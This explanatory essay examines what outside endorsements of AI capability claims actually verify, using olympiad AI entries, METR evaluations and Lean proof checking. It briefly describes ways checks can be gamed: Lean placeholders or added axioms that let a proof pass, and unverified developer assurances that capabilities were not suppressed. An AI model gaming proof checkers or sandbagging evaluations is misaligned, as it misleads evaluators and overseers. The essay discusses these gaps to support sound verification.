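# What Third-Party Endorsements of AI Capability Claims Attest To

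## What it means for an outsider to confirm an AI result

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their AI models had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, from a yearly contest for school students. But the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or the absence of human help, as the mathematician Emily Riehl reported in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

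Developers of AI systems often back an announcement by citing an outsider, such as a contest, testing organisation, certifier, university or journal. Most readers cannot repeat the work, since the model may be unreleased and the run expensive, so they rely heavily on the outsider's name. Yet the outsider has usually checked one part of the claim, most often whether the answers were right, and readers easily assume that the check covered the whole claim. Financial auditors call a similar problem the expectations gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, defines it as the gap between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job that auditors have.

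### The terms

The *claimant* is the company or team that announces a result and cites an outsider in support. The *attestor* is the outside person or body whose statement the claimant cites. An *attestation* is a statement of what the attestor checked, the criteria it used, and the result.

The definition of attestation follows ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, which means showing whether a product, process or organisation meets requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-sharing project, defines it as the "issue of a statement, based on a decision", that somebody has demonstrated the "fulfilment of specified requirements". The statement conveys assurance but does not, by itself, give a legal guarantee. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation.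 Claims can be assessed as well as products, so the vocabulary fits a company's announcement well enough.

The ISO/IEC standard also requires a third party to be independent of the provider and to have no interest in using what is being assessed. Consultants who act for a company and under its control count as the first party, whoever employs them. If a developer hires mathematicians to grade its model's proofs and controls their work, the standard treats this as self-assessment, even though they may grade the proofs well.

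The *scope* of an attestation is what the attestor examined, and the attestation covers only that. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured how OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max performed on software tasks. It stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), the risks of misuse or the model's ability to persuade people. Citing that evaluation as evidence that the model is safe overall therefore goes beyond its scope.

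*Criteria* are the rules or standard the attestor judged by, such as a marking scheme. ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, explains that accountants working under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, may accept a job only if they expect the intended readers to have access to the criteria. The rule would suit AI results too, because readers learn little from "nine correct answers" if they can't find out whether the marker required a full proof or only a correct final number.

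A *representation* is something the claimant told the attestor and the attestor did not check. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains a table of them, including OpenAI's statements that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed them true for the assessment.

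### Support without a check

*Endorsement* is the wider word and covers any expression of support by an outsider, whether or not the outsider checked anything. The Federal Trade Commission's definition for US advertising is similarly broad. It covers promotional messages that consumers are likely to believe reflect the "opinions, beliefs, findings, or experiences" of somebody other than the advertiser (eCFR). Findings may rest on a check, but the definition also includes opinions, which need not.

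Participation attests to less than it seems to. One of the people who mark the olympiad wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that no formal agreements or rules governed the AI companies' participation. Academic authorship is limited in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues caution in their paper, which has more than forty authors, that except for the corresponding author, being listed does not mean that a person agrees with every claim or imply any endorsement by their employer.

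Sponsorship is relevant to how much to trust an attestor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025) calls for clear disclosure of ties that might affect the weight of an endorsement and that the audience would not expect, which can include payment, free products and early access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but receives model access and usage credits from companies. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each evaluation either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". These labels don't describe what METR examined, and an outsider's ties to a company, or lack of them, don't show how much of a result the outsider checked, if any.

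Praise is easiest to mistake for a finding when it comes from someone with the authority to make one. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) quotes Dolinar calling the progress of AI models in mathematics "very exciting", but also includes his caution about what the organisers could not verify.

Permission to announce a result is a decision about publication, and either the company or the outsider may need it from the other. Contest organizers may tell a company when it can release its score. A company may have the right to approve an evaluator's text, as OpenAI did when METR evaluated its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reported that the review had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust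 formal oversight".

### The five premises

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced Google DeepMind's olympiad result with the outsider's authority packed into one adverb. A reader who goes from such a headline to a belief about what the AI can do relies on five premises:

1. The answers are correct.
2. The system that the claimant names produced them.
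3. People did not help in ways that matter.
4. The method and the compute (the computing used, whether in operations, tokens, time or money) were as the claimant describes.
5. Success on this task shows the wider ability that the claimant asserts.

A grader who reads a proof learns whether it is valid, but can't tell from the page whether the credited model, another model, or a professor wrote it.

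A product name alone may not identify the system tested, because it can cover several versions with different models, settings or surrounding software. OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, the final one and another labelled "railfree". The surrounding software can matter as much as the model. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, running in METR's own scaffold (software that gives a model tools, runs it repeatedly or selects among its answers), had an even chance of completing tasks that take people about 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR's preliminary estimate was below one hour.

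Some human involvement is unavoidable, since somebody has to enter the problem and start the run. Human help matters when it supplies part of the solution, such as a hint or an expert's choice among several drafts. If software makes that choice, the result is still the machine's, but it has been selected from several attempts. Riehl describes this practice, called "best-of-n", in which a model writes many solutions, grades them itself and picks the strongest. She compares it to several students who work separately and hand in only their best paper. That paper is legitimate, but it is a poor guide to what one student does in one attempt.

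Confirming who wrote a set of answers, and how, is different from confirming that an AI has a wider ability. The first concerns the past, and ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming claims about past events and results. Claims about a future use call for "validation", which confirms only that they are plausible. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* questioned whether results from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad showed a wider ability. Epoch AI judged, for example, that the obvious approach worked on one of the problems the models solved, and the models failed on the problem it rated as very hard. That argument concerned how much one contest could show at the time, and other evidence can establish a wider ability. METR gives a similar warning about software, where it had found that agents generally did better on benchmarks than in messier settings. Some agents that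 could solve hour-long coding tasks still made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine.

An attestor can confirm one premise while the others still rest on the claimant's word. Suppose a reader gives each of the five premises a 90 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If an attestor proves that the answers are correct, the chance rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. In practice the premises are correlated, since a company that reports its compute honestly is probably honest about human help as well, so both figures would be higher. Even so, a perfect check of the answers raises the total only modestly.

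### Watched, tested or told

When an attestor states how a result came about, it matters whether the attestor watched it happen, tested it, or heard it from the claimant. Auditors have long made this distinction. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees US auditors, is explicit about the limits of such evidence.

Watching a process gives direct evidence of it, but only while the auditor is looking, and people may work differently when observed. Testing includes recalculation, in which the auditor checks the arithmetic, and reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that company staff originally carried out. Inquiry means asking people who should know. Under the PCAOB's rule, answers from company staff are not sufficient evidence by themselves, and more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so repeated assurances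 from a company's press office would not be enough.

An attestor who only reads a document the claimant produced, such as a log file, is still relying on the claimant's account. The PCAOB expects an auditor who uses company-produced information to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over it. A cloud provider's electronic bill needs similar care if it arrives through the company, because the company could have altered it. Brundage and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. In their scheme, audits that offer less confidence rely more on what the company says.

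Suppose a developer says its new model can solve research-level mathematics problems. A university department writes ten problems, keeps them secret, and emails them to the developer one morning. The developer runs the model on its own machines and returns ten answers that evening. Two professors mark the answers against a scheme they wrote beforehand and find nine correct. The developer says the model made one attempt at each problem, taking about forty minutes, and that nobody helped it.

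| Premise | What the department did | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are correct (nine of ten) | Marked all ten against its own scheme | Tested |
| The named model produced them | Read the name in the developer's email | Told |
| People did not help | Read the developer's assurance | Told |
| One attempt per problem, forty minutes each | Read the developer's assurance | Told |
| The model can solve research-level mathematics | Nothing beyond the ten problems | Inference from nine answers |

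The department also knows firsthand that it wrote the problems itself. This is valuable because it makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorised published solutions. But the problems were secret only until Monday morning, and a full working day passed between the questions and the answers.

Suppose the department now sends an observer to the developer's office. She watches staff paste in the problems, sees nobody type during the run, and sees each answer appear after forty minutes. This gives the department evidence about whether anyone in that room helped the model. But she hasn't seen the data centre, so she couldn't tell if a hundred copies of the model were working on each problem in parallel, or if a different model was answering.

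Suppose the department instead gets its own account and has its staff run ten new problems, of which the model solves eight. That is a real test of whatever system is behind the account. But the department still has only the developer's word that the same system ran on Monday.

A score of nine out of ten also comes from a small sample. If the problems were drawn at random from a larger pool, an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's success rate on that pool would run from about 56 per cent to nearly 100. If the professors chose problems they found interesting, that range has no clear meaning. Under a similar PCAOB rule, an auditor who tests hand-picked items cannot project the results to the rest.

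### Unchecked premises can be true

A claim can be true even if the department only heard it from the developer. The developer knows which model it ran, and a lie that a former employee could expose would seriously harm it. The department didn't say whether humans helped, but that isn't evidence that they did. On that point, readers still have only the developer's word and whatever reasons they have to trust it.

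Later public tests can also provide evidence that the first attestor could not. After the 2025 olympiad, Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported a gold-level result on that year's problems. They used three publicly available models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, with an openly described scaffold that has the system check and refine its solutions. According to Riehl, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had produced no completely correct solutions in a parallel test by the website MathArena, so the scaffold and the extra compute it used presumably made much of the difference. Huang and Yang claim to have avoided contamination (a model having seen the problems in training) only for models released before the contest. Even so, their result is good evidence that AI systems of that period could solve these problems, which makes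 the scores OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in July easier to believe. It does not show how many attempts the companies made or how much hardware they used.

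## Checking the answers: olympiad graders and proof checkers

The premise that an answer is correct is usually the easiest of the five for an outsider to check. A mathematician can judge a written proof without access to the model or the company. The olympiad has a careful procedure for judging school students' proofs, and the argument over the 2025 AI results was largely about how closely anyone had followed it.

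### How the olympiad marks its students

The contest has three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day and up to seven points per problem. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the national teams and the host share the marking. Before the exam, the Jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme for each problem. The host's markers, called coordinators, keep these schemes confidential. After the exam, each team's leader and deputy assess their own students' scripts against the scheme, and the coordinators assess them independently. Two coordinators then meet the team's representatives and try to agree on a whole-number score.

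If they agree, both sides sign. If they don't, the dispute goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator, and as a last resort to the Jury. The Jury also has to approve every student's score. The leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem coordinate the scores of the host country's students, so the hosts do not mark their own team.

Most of this grading process matters for imperfect proofs. Almost any competent mathematician will give seven points to a proof that is complete and clear. But students who leave the same gap must lose the same number of points, so the coordinators on a problem consult each other and the captain. Students also write in their own languages, and a team leader can point out a valid step that a coordinator has missed.

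The regulations define official scores only for contestants, who are school students on national teams and may not take a computer into the exam room. Neither the general regulations nor the annual ones for 2026 have a clause on AI entries, so an AI company that wanted its model's proofs marked had to arrange it some other way. Deputy leaders and some observers could ask to sit the 2026 exam, but under the rules this did not make them participants in the contest.

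### What happened to the AI scripts in 2025

OpenAI announced its result on a Saturday, and Google followed on Monday. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, repeated a rumour that Google had been waiting for its publicity staff, but later corrected it. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, publicly criticised OpenAI for announcing its result ahead of the students and the expert review, according to Particle.news' *Google and OpenAI Claim Unofficial Gold at Math Olympiad, Prompting Benchmarking Debate*.

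OpenAI had chosen its own graders. Its researcher Alexander Wei wrote in a post, quoted in Himalaya Times (2025), that for each problem "three former IMO medalists independently graded the model's submitted proof". Former medallists are well qualified to grade proofs, and three independent readings are better than one, but they did not follow the olympiad's procedure, which involves team leaders, captains and comparisons across hundreds of scripts. If OpenAI also controlled their work, the grading would count as self-assessment under the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

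Google's wording was stronger. Luong and Lockhart wrote that the company belonged to an "inaugural cohort" whose results IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified", using "the same criteria as for student solutions".

Someone who helped set and mark the 2025 problems disputed this kind of language the next day. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a personal blog post, the grader called any claim that AI solutions had been "officially graded" a misrepresentation "at best". The grader argued that asking a couple of individual coordinators for their opinion is very different from sending scripts through a channel that all the officials have endorsed, including those who led the problem setting and the coordination.

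According to the same post, one AI company announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At a dinner just after the closing ceremony, employees of another company then brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The post names neither company, so it doesn't establish that the solutions were Google's. It is consistent with the coordinator's account that no formal agreements or rules governed the companies' participation.

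A coordinator who reads a proof on a laptop at dinner can still tell whether it is correct. But no team leader takes part, there is no second reading to compare with, and there is probably no problem captain to rule on a doubtful step. Nobody outside the room can know which marking scheme the coordinator had in mind.

Google and its critic may both be right, because "official" can mean two things. It can mean that the IMO's leadership endorsed the marks, and Google had a statement from the president to that effect. It can also mean that the scripts went through the procedure in the regulations, which is evidently how the grader understood the word. Luong and Lockhart do not say how many coordinators read Google's proofs, how long they took or who chose them, and those details would largely settle the matter.

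The dispute matters less to whether the proofs were correct. Each company reported 35 points, with full marks on five problems and zero on the sixth, and full marks are easier for a grader to judge than partial credit. Both companies also published their proofs, so any mathematician could check them for mistakes.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) points out that 35 was exactly the threshold for gold. If a strict coordinator had taken off one point for a badly justified step, the result would have been silver, but the evidence about what the model could do would hardly have changed. The marking therefore matters a good deal to readers interested in the medal, while those who want to know whether AI could solve five olympiad problems can mostly rely on the published proofs.

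### What the IMO's president confirmed

Google's post includes a statement from Gregor Dolinar, who wrote, "We can confirm that Google DeepMind has reached the much-desired milestone," and gave the score as "35 out of a possible 42 points — a gold medal score". He called the solutions "astonishing in many respects" and said graders had found them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

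The first part is an attestation because it gives a result on a known scale. "Astonishing" is praise, but the remark about clarity is also a finding, which graders are well placed to make because it concerns only what is on the page.

His caution that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods still applied. Particle.news also reports that he said a correct proof is valid no matter who produced it. Together, his statements confirm the first premise for Google's answers but leave the company to vouch for where the answers came from.

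Google's post agrees with Dolinar in its closing note, which states that the IMO confirmed the answers as "complete and correct solutions" and that its review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model". The note does not mention human help or computing, as Dolinar did, though "processes" presumably covers both. The wording is accurate and clear, but the note is easy to miss because it comes after the acknowledgements, which list well over a hundred people and thank Dolinar for his "support and endorsement". The phrase "officially graded and certified" appears much earlier, in the third paragraph.

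Google also volunteered details that graders could not have learned from the proofs and that readers know only from Google. It had given the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added some general hints on approaching IMO problems to the model's instructions.

The episode made other contest organisers wary. When the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics discussed AI companies that had been invited to compete on site, one member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning, according to the published minutes (IOI, 2025).

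### The perfect scores of 2026

A year later, two Chinese companies said their AI systems had scored 100 per cent on the 2026 problems. Huawei made the claim for Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, made it for dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited Xiaohongshu alone with the first perfect score by an AI model.

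The conditions sound tighter than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had a set time to submit their answers. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers would grade its solutions and that the test "strictly prohibited" human intervention, but did not say in its statement whether anybody checked for such intervention. Van Weelie (2026) reports in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that the company later called its score "officially certified". Van Weelie also points out that the score belongs to a branch of the model inside custom software, not the version the company released in August.

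NVIDIA's entry gives the best evidence that the 2026 marking was a real test. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on its Nemotron system, reports that official IMO graders marked all the system's submitted proofs and awarded 30 points, one above the gold threshold. Two AI verifiers, working without the official marking schemes, had estimated its score at about 32 when time ran out. The human graders were stricter, which makes it harder to believe that they accepted AI scripts without proper scrutiny and lends some support to Xiaohongshu's score of 42.

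Still, these descriptions of the marking come from the companies. The 2026 regulations don't cover how graders should treat a model's proof, or whether the Jury approves its score as it does a student's. A short public note from the IMO listing the entries, scores and procedure would answer most of the questions left over from 2025.

### When AI models do the marking

Outsiders soon ran the 2026 problems themselves. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave them to four systems: one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Axiom Math, and Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI. The Standard reports that, by Das's account, all four scored 42, but it does not identify who marked the proofs.

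Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes its marking in more detail. Cline, which makes a coding tool, tested eight models. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, scored each proof from zero to seven without knowing which model had written it, and a third settled their disagreements. Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, so its totals are upper limits rather than estimates of what a single sitting would produce. GPT-5.6 Sol got 42. Kimi K3 got 35, seven points fewer than in Das's run.

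*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that runs other companies' models over long tasks, uses a stricter rule. A complete proof earned seven points, and one that left any essential step unproved earned zero. A different AI model from the one that wrote the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems under this rule, but in Cline's test it lost a point on the third problem.

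| System | Points out of 42 | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 branch | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO graders, according to the company |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | about 32 | Two AI verifiers |
| Kimi K3, run by Das | 42 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3, run by Cline | 35 | Two AI models, and a third for disagreements |
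| Claude Fable 5, run by Cline | 41 | Two AI models, and a third for disagreements |
| Claude Fable 5, in *AutoFyn Technical Report* | 42 | An AI auditor, with three past medallists reviewing |

The two figures for Kimi K3 may differ because the two sets of markers grade differently, or because they graded different proofs, since a model writes a new one each time it runs. To separate the two explanations, both sets of markers would have to grade the same proofs. Cline published its models' solutions, so this is possible for half of the comparison.

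The marking rule alone can decide whether a model gets a gold medal. Cline's markers gave Kimi K3 35 points, with the full seven on four problems, four on another and three on the last. If incomplete proofs earned nothing, the same answers would score 28, one point short of gold. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model behind Cline's headline about a gold medal for 12 cents, would fall from 30 points to 21.

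Marker error could also account for that margin. NVIDIA's AI verifiers were about two points more generous than the IMO's graders. If Cline's were equally generous, DeepSeek's 30 would become 28, again below the threshold. One comparison can't establish that AI markers are always too generous, and Cline's also had reference solutions to work from. But a score one point above the cutoff, from a marker nobody has compared with the official graders, is weak evidence for a gold medal. It is still good evidence that a cheap public model could solve several of the problems, and the reruns together make the companies' perfect scores more plausible.

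### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof checker removes this kind of judgement from the marking. In Lean, a programming language widely used in AI mathematics, a person or a model first states the theorem formally, using definitions from a shared library. The proof must then derive that statement from the axioms by valid logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step and gives no partial credit, rejecting the proof if any step is invalid.

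A few loopholes remain. An author can leave a placeholder where part of the proof should be, and Lean will give only a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part. A reader can find either trick in seconds by using a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, along with any placeholders. Software such as SafeVerify automates this check and also confirms that the author has proved the statement that was set.

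The kernel confirms only that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms, but it does so with about as much assurance as mathematics offers. That assurance depends very little on who the attestor is, since anybody with the file and a suitable computer can rerun the check, which an auditor would call reperformance. The olympiad's graders can't offer this, because a second panel might judge the same gap in a proof differently.

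A proof checker is no better than a human grader at establishing the other premises, because its kernel would accept the same text whoever wrote it.

### Whether the formal statement means the same thing

The kernel also can't tell whether the formal statement means what the original problem meant. Somebody has to read both and compare them.

Olympiad problems often ask for all the numbers with some property P. In formal terms, the solver must prove that the set of numbers with property P equals some answer S. If the solver can write S in any form, it can write "the set of numbers with property P", and the proof takes one line because every set equals itself. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, even though it doesn't solve the problem.

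Other mismatches come from Lean's conventions. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the result is never below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who forgets this can produce a statement that looks identical to the original but has a different meaning.

Some of these mistakes are easy to notice because they make the statement impossible to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. If the translator leaves out "positive", the statement becomes false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. No valid proof exists, and the failure to find one will lead the translator to recheck the statement. If the translator instead writes "for some n greater than 2" where the theorem has "for any", the statement is true but far too easy to prove. A proof for n = 3 alone would be enough, and mathematicians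 have had one since the eighteenth century. Reviewers should therefore look hardest for ways in which the formal statement is weaker than the original. A stronger statement does no harm, because the original follows from it.

According to Luong and Lockhart, Google's silver-medal result at the 2024 olympiad depended on experts who translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean and then translated the proofs back. The 2025 system worked in ordinary language throughout, so it needed no translators, but people had to grade its proofs again.

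*Magenta* (2026) describes a system that reasons about a problem in ordinary language and also produces a Lean proof, to try to get the benefits of both. For the 2026 olympiad, a solution counted as complete only if it passed Lean and SafeVerify and then a final judge. The judge compared the original problem and the informal reasoning with the formal version, and rejected the solution if the formal version differed in substance or lacked an argument that appeared in the informal text.

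The kernel's answer is nearly certain, but the final judge's is less reliable because it depends on interpreting meaning. A wrong judgment would let a mistranslated problem through with a valid proof attached. The system's developers evidently did not consider these two stages enough for scoring, since they also had an AI model mark the solutions and asked a former IMO medallist to mark them independently.

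### Fermat and the finite simple groups

Two computer-checked proofs from 2026 show how much this reading can vary. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

Checking that the formal statement matches the theorem is about as easy as it could be, because the theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. A reader with a little training can do it in minutes. The known proofs use far more difficult mathematics, including elliptic curves and modular forms, but a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can ignore that. Even if a definition inside the proof were nonstandard, the kernel would still have verified that the final statement follows.

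In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple ones are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, completed the computer-checked version in 24 days.

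For this theorem, the definitions are part of the statement. A reader who wants to confirm that the formal version matches what group theorists mean has to check how it defines each family and each of the 26 exceptions. If one family were defined too broadly, the theorem would be weaker than the real one, but the kernel would still accept its proof. Checking the definitions takes a specialist, but it is far less work than refereeing 15,000 pages.

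The project also helps show how well people check proofs, because it exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that specialists had missed or passed over. An olympiad proof is usually a page or two, and a good coordinator can hold all of it in mind. No referee can do that with the classification, so checking by the kernel adds much more there than it would in a school contest.

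Both theorems are correct, and mathematicians had proved both before any AI was involved. In these two cases, the speed of the AI work and the small amount of human work are new. The figures of 11 days and 24 days, and the descriptions of how agents and staff divided the labour, come from Anthropic and Axiom Math.

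## Checking for human help and contest conditions

A finished answer rarely shows how much of it a person supplied. To find out, someone has to watch the AI work or review a record of what it did. Programming contests are better equipped for this than most attestors because they already have supervised halls, fixed time limits and software that logs every submission. Three contests made arrangements for AI entries in 2025 and 2026, and each handled human help differently.

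### Where people can step in

A person who restates a problem in cleaner notation, describes a diagram in words or splits the problem into smaller questions may be doing part of the solver's work, whereas pasting the problem into the model unchanged gives it no help.

Whether a prompt counts as human help depends mostly on when it was written. Advice that people write before anyone has seen the problems is part of the system, much like its training. But if a mathematician reads problem 3 and then types "Try induction", that is a hint, and it could be worth most of that problem's marks.

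If a model writes twenty programs and an expert picks out the only sound one, the expert has contributed the judgement that it is sound, even if they don't change any of its code.

Telling the model that line 40 is wrong is a correction, even if no one edits the line. A person who knows the answer also corrects the model by saying "wrong, try again," because the model can make a lot of progress by guessing until the complaints stop.

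Restarting a failed run is harder to classify. Bringing back a crashed server is maintenance, but stopping a run because the model has taken an unproductive approach amounts to rejecting its answer early. An observer watching from a distance can't tell which of these happened.

The answer itself doesn't show whether a person helped at any stage. An observer can see most of the prompting, choosing among outputs, correcting and restarting that happens in the room with her, but she can't see who wrote the instructions beforehand or whether a colleague is helping remotely. A complete log of the model's inputs and outputs would help with both, but the entrant usually keeps that log.

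A successful outcome may not reveal whether a person or an AI produced it. In the US fraud case against the founder of Nate, a shopping app, the allegation is that people made purchases that the company attributed to AI. A customer whose order arrived would have had no reason to suspect this. Checking deliveries would have confirmed that the service worked, but not whether AI made the purchases.

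For a service like that, an attestor would have to sample transactions and report how often staff step in, because a yes-or-no answer about human help isn't informative enough. "Our AI makes the purchases, and staff handle exceptions" would be a fair description if the AI completed 95 of every 100 orders and passed the other five to staff, but badly misleading if the AI completed five and staff did the rest. A contest has only a handful of problems, so a single intervention can decide the result, and the organisers can forbid human help.

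Research mathematics has no such prohibition. A wiki on the Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, sorts AI contributions by the part people played. This tells readers more than "solved by AI" would, but the boundaries are hard to draw. A mathematician who chooses a promising problem, asks for a proof, notices a gap and requests a repair, all without writing any of the final text, could end up with the same proof as one who only pastes in the problem. Anyone sorting the two cases therefore has to rely on the mathematicians' own accounts or their chat transcripts.

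### One company in the hall, four elsewhere

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. AI companies took part in the 2025 contest in Sucre, Bolivia, as a "pioneer project". According to IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), the president, Sun Teck Tan, told the national delegations that one company was competing on site under supervision, at the same time as the students, and that four were competing off site, where the extent of human intervention "could not be guaranteed".

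Minutes of the IOI committee from that July also show that the companies had signed no agreements and that only the on-site company had a protocol to follow. They record two remote entrants, both starting an hour into each contest day. The lack of a protocol for remote entrants seems to matter more than the lack of a supervisor. Without a written rule, one remote team might have counted restarting a stalled run as human help and avoided it, while the other restarted its runs, and both could honestly have reported that nobody helped.

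The companies had to wait a week before announcing results. The wait protected the students' news coverage but did not affect how the companies got their scores.

OpenAI competed in the online track, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). It beat the other AI entrants and would have ranked sixth against the 330 human contestants, under the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap. The contest's software can count submissions and score programs but can't detect who wrote them, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's word about human help. The label "online track" is accurate, but few readers would guess from it what Tan had told the delegations.

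Keeping the problems secret depended on many people besides the AI companies. Team leaders received each day's tasks the evening before to translate them for their students. Martin Mareš of the technical committee told them not to use online AI tools for this, and the organisers supplied a machine translation system with privacy guarantees. When somebody asked how to keep the wrong people out of the translation room, two officials acknowledged that this had often been a problem without a good solution. An observer who arrives when the contest starts can't rule out that students or models had early access to the tasks, though none of this suggests that an AI company did.

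OpenAI was also one of three new sponsors Tan thanked after the IOI had lost a major sponsor. When Mexico's delegation asked how much the AI companies were paying to take part, officials would not give figures, though one committee member said he felt it was not enough. Delegations repeatedly complained about the lack of transparency. In a straw poll, a solid majority said they were "mostly okay" with that year's AI contest, on the understanding that this implied no support for future ones. The sponsorship is a reason to want clear rules, but the IOI's president volunteered the weakness in the remote arrangements, which counts in the organisers' favour.

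The scientific committee wanted companies to bring their hardware to the contest, where the IOI could monitor it and enforce limits. The aim was to leave "no room for cheating", including uncontrolled human intervention and leaked tasks. On-site monitoring would be a much stronger check, but it is awkward for the largest models, which run in data centres. If a company brings only a laptop connected to its own servers, most of the system remains outside the hall, where the IOI can't monitor it.

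In February 2026 the IOI's committee met in Tashkent to prepare for that summer's contest. According to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings*, Tan intended to hold another AI contest in a "more proper and formal way". The secretary, J.P. Pretti, pointed out that the committee had not agreed to one. The members seemed cautious but open, and set up a working group. One member stressed the need for a clear plan by June.

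At least one AI system attempted the 2026 IOI problems during the contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that a specialised Nemotron system scored 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best student's score of 498.27. The researchers know of no earlier AI that beat the top human on an IOI problem set.

The researchers ran the system during the contest itself, so it could not have trained on published solutions, and they held it to the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The score is good evidence of what the system could do, with the researchers vouching for these conditions. Their abstract doesn't mention an outside supervisor, an official entry or a limit on human help, so the score is not evidence that the IOI went ahead with an AI contest.

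### Two sets of terms at the ICPC

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in Baku, Azerbaijan, 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems, and only perfect solutions earned points. Software runs each submitted program on test data, so a marking dispute like the one that followed the mathematics olympiad is unlikely.

Google and OpenAI both entered the contest, but under different conditions. Google's model competed in "a remote online environment" under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students, according to Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. It solved ten problems, eight of them within 45 minutes, including one that no university team solved.

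OpenAI solved all twelve problems. VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it "officially competed in the onsite AI track". According to the statement, OpenAI received the problems in the same PDF as the students and submitted its programs to the contest's Local Judge, which handled them "identically and concurrently" with the teams' submissions.

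Experienced competitors found these descriptions hard to interpret. Under jonathanirvings's post on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, one commenter quoted an announcement that OpenAI's models had succeeded "under ICPC oversight" and wondered what the oversight involved. Another quoted the statement that the "OpenAI team was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and suspected that OpenAI had better conditions than Google. A third thought Google's entry sounded like people using Gemini, while OpenAI's sounded fully automated. Someone replied that they had read the press releases the opposite way.

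"Onsite" and "remote" describe where an entry took place. An observer in Baku could have watched OpenAI's staff there, which would have some value as a check, but the models presumably ran in a data centre elsewhere. "Oversight" and "guidance" are even vaguer. Either could mean that a referee sat beside the operator for five hours, or that someone emailed instructions for connecting to the judging system.

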